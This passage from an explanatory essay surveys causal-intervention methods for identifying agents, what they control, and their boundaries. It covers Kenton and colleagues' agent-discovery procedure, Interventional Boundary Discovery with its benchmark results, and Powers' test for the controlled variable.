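If the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it. The training process is part of an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. A trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent by itself.

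Kennaway's controller fails in the same way. If someone reverses the effect of its output, the same rule makes an error of 1 grow to 2.7 in 0.01 seconds instead of shrinking. So under this definition, a system can regulate well without being an agent. The boundary also depends partly on the period considered, because including a system's design or training can turn a non-agent into an agent.

#### Where the procedure fails

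Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct result under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change of mechanism, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Each agent's decisions must affect its own utility, and no two agents may share a utility.

When a person and a robot share a utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because the procedure would find no boundary between a person and a robot built to want what that person wants. The procedure also misses one of two agents when each agent's actions affect only the other's utility.

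The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Leaving out the cheese makes the mouse's position the utility, and leaving out a decision turns its effects into decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and add that the model's level of detail may determine whether the procedure finds an agent.

Some commenters on *discovering agents*, an online post about the paper, object to the division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. One asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and concludes that the paper gives no full procedure for identifying agents in a physical system. Roman Leventov argues that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it or observe it separately. He also points out that people can change their policy after a single event, whereas the procedure treats policies as fixed within each trial.

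One of the paper's authors replied that a reflex would have evolved differently in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. The author hoped to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. The author also said the work's main value is conceptual, because nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. This is a fair defence of the definition, but a researcher with an unlabelled simulation still has no practical way to search it for agents.

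Even with ten binary variables, Step 1 requires up to 23,040 comparisons, before counting the mechanisms. The variables form 90 ordered pairs, and for each pair the other eight variables have 256 possible settings. More efficient methods exist, but they require further assumptions.

Later work uses adaptation to learn what an agent's decisions depend on. An algorithm in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) mixes two interventions in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes. For example, suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in some share of trials and otherwise leaves its placement alone. An optimal mouse switches from right to left when this share reaches 44%, because the cheese is then on the right in half of all trials. An observer can work out from this switch that the cheese was originally on the right with probability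 0.5/0.56, or about 0.9. The method requires an agent that is already known and responds optimally.

### Finding what an agent can control

A more practical method starts with a known agent and finds which variables its actions affect. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) calls this Interventional Boundary Discovery. The method addresses a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a program's observations may include many distractors, which are variables its actions cannot affect.

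Observational data can make a distractor look more controllable than a variable the program controls. Suppose a hidden variable with variance 1 affects both the action and a distractor, each with independent noise of variance 0.1. The variable the program controls equals the action plus noise of variance 1.1. The action has 0.876 nats of mutual information with the distractor, but only 0.347 nats with the controlled variable. Choosing actions at random removes the hidden variable's influence on them, so the action and the distractor become independent.

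The method has four steps:

1. Run the system 80 times with a simple exploratory policy, for 200 steps each.
2. Run it another 80 times with actions drawn uniformly at random.
3. For each observed variable, calculate its average absolute change over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and test whether the two sets of runs differ.
4. Correct for the number of tests, and keep only the variables that differ. The program then trains on these alone.

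Liu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks with 6, 50 or 100 distractors, in 12 combinations. They compared it with an oracle, a program that receives exactly the variables its actions can affect. They report that their method matched the oracle's return, or total reward, in 11 of the 12 settings. In the hard version of a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, there were 17 real variables and 100 distractors:

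| Variables used for training | Average return |
|---|---|
| All 117 | 63 |
| Selected by mutual information | 33 |
| Selected by Interventional Boundary Discovery | 436 |
| The 17 real variables (oracle) | 472 |

Selecting variables by mutual information did worse than no selection, even though Liu and colleagues gave the method the number of variables to keep. A separate experiment confirmed that confounding was the reason. When a hidden process drove both the actions and 12 distractors, the accuracy of mutual-information selection fell from 0.92 to 0.40 (1 is perfect), while that of the interventional method stayed near 0.94.

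This is good evidence that randomised actions help when distractors are misleading. But the count of 11 slightly overstates the method's success, because it includes a hopping task in which both the method and the oracle had an average return of only 6. With few distractors, selection sometimes made no difference. In the easy version of a walking task, training on all the variables gave a return of 857, compared with 854 for the new method.

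This boundary separates what an agent can affect from what it can't, which differs from the boundary between an agent and its environment. For example, a ball that a robot can kick is on the same side as the robot's legs. Using the method also requires knowing which variables are the agent's actions, so it cannot find an agent in unlabelled data.

### Effects that do not show

Interventional methods need their own version of faithfulness, called interventional faithfulness, which assumes that if one variable affects another, intervening on the first visibly changes the second. Liu and colleagues make this assumption and also assume that their chosen statistic will detect the change.

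Their default statistic measures how much a variable moves from step to step, so it misses an action that changes only the variable's average level. When they added six variables that actions affected only in this way to an arm-reaching task, the method found none of them. It found all six once they added a test of the average level.

In Rule 90, even a complete comparison of distributions can miss a direct effect. Suppose the initial cells are fair coin flips and an experimenter sets initial cell 1 to 0 in some runs and 1 in others. After one step, cell 0 is a fair coin flip in both groups. But if the experimenter repeats a single run and changes only initial cell 1, cell 0 always changes. Detecting the effect this way requires restoring the system to exactly the same state, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible with an organism.

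A good controller also hides effects, as the outflow did in the settled bathtub. Changing the disturbance in Kennaway's example barely changes the perception, so it reveals little about what the controller senses. Randomising the controller's output works better because it breaks the feedback loop, and the perception then follows the output one for one.

Setting the perception directly is harder. Kennaway notes that an experimenter must either overpower the controller or just add another disturbance for it to counteract, which he compares to attaching a prosthesis instead of doing surgery. Suppose the reference is 0 and an experimenter holds the perception at 1 for ten seconds. The controller's output falls by 100 per second, to −1,000. A real device would reach its limits long before then, and its behaviour at those limits might reveal little about its normal operation. Replaying a recorded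 trajectory avoids this problem because the controller receives only inputs it has already handled.

### Variables that can be set in several ways

An intervention also needs a clear meaning. Suppose two rooms are at 18°C and 22°C, and an experimenter wants to raise their average from 20°C to 21°C. There are many ways to do so:

| Intervention | Occupant's room | Other room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
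| Warm both rooms by 1°C | 19°C | 23°C | 21°C |
| Warm only the occupant's room | 20°C | 22°C | 21°C |
| Warm only the other room | 18°C | 24°C | 21°C |

The effect on the occupant depends on which method the experimenter chooses, and the same ambiguity affects boundary tests. If the weather warms the occupant's room by 1°C, the experimenter can keep the average at 20°C by cooling either room. The occupant feels the change only if the experimenter cools the other room. A derived variable is a closed boundary only if the inside stays the same under every way of holding the variable fixed.

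Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and set, and to avoid variables whose values can rule each other out. This excludes an average if the model also contains the values being averaged.

A variable that is an exact function of another can still be a separate physical component, and intervening on it can then settle questions that observation cannot. In the earlier example, X was a number from 0 to 3, Y was whether X was odd, and Z was a noisy copy of Y. Observational data could not show whether Z responded to Y or directly to X. Suppose Y is an indicator light, and an experimenter turns it on while X is 0. Z will be 1 with probability 0.9 if it responds to the light, but only 0.1 if it responds to X. If Y is only a name for whether X is odd, this experiment is impossible because 0 is even.

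*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) shows how much such interventions can help. Its method looks for the causal graph that best predicts how the system behaves under interventions. On a medical model with 413 variables, many of them deterministic, it made an average of two mistakes, compared with 422.4 for a rival method. The paper's method does not strictly require ordinary faithfulness, but its guarantee requires interventions on every variable and no hidden common causes. Intervening on a variable must also detectably change the variables it affects, so the guarantee does not cover effects that a controller hides.

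### Permission to disturb the system

Researchers can restart a simulation or override parts of a trained network as often as they like, but testing a person's boundary directly would require controlling what the person senses while changing their surroundings. This could violate the boundary that davidad's proposed safety rules are meant to protect. An AI system following such rules would therefore need to learn people's boundaries from less intrusive evidence, or people would have to specify them.

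### The test for a controlled variable

An experimenter can also find controllers by looking for disturbances that don't have their expected effect. William Powers developed a method for this called the test for the controlled variable. As Kennaway describes it, the experimenter looks for a variable that stays nearly constant despite a disturbance that should clearly change it, and then for something else that changes to oppose the disturbance.

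An experimenter who knew that disturbances add directly to P in Kennaway's controller would expect a push of 1 to raise P by 1. But after 0.05 seconds, P has risen by only 0.007 and O has fallen by 0.993. This suggests that O is the output of a system controlling P. The experimenter can check by preventing O from changing and repeating the push. If P now rises by 1, the change in O had cancelled most of the first push.

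This check also helps rule out other explanations. A heavy object may barely move when pushed, but it has no opposing output to block. Two causal paths may also cancel by coincidence, as in the birth control pill example, but such a coincidence is unlikely to protect the variable against disturbances that arrive by other routes, whereas a controller counteracts anything that changes what it senses.

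The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle. Kennaway's controller takes about 0.01 seconds to respond, so it would barely counteract a disturbance that reversed every millisecond. The experimenter also needs to know that the disturbance would affect the variable if the controller were absent.

Further disturbances can show exactly what the system controls. Kennaway's candle, for example, shows that a thermostat controls its own temperature rather than the room's, because the candle cools the room while the thermostat stays at nearly the same temperature. Opening a window alone would suggest that the thermostat controls the room's temperature.

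We can disturb a variable to see whether a system currently keeps it steady. A thermostat passes this test, although Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. We can also change what the system's actions do, to see whether it can find another way to achieve the same result.
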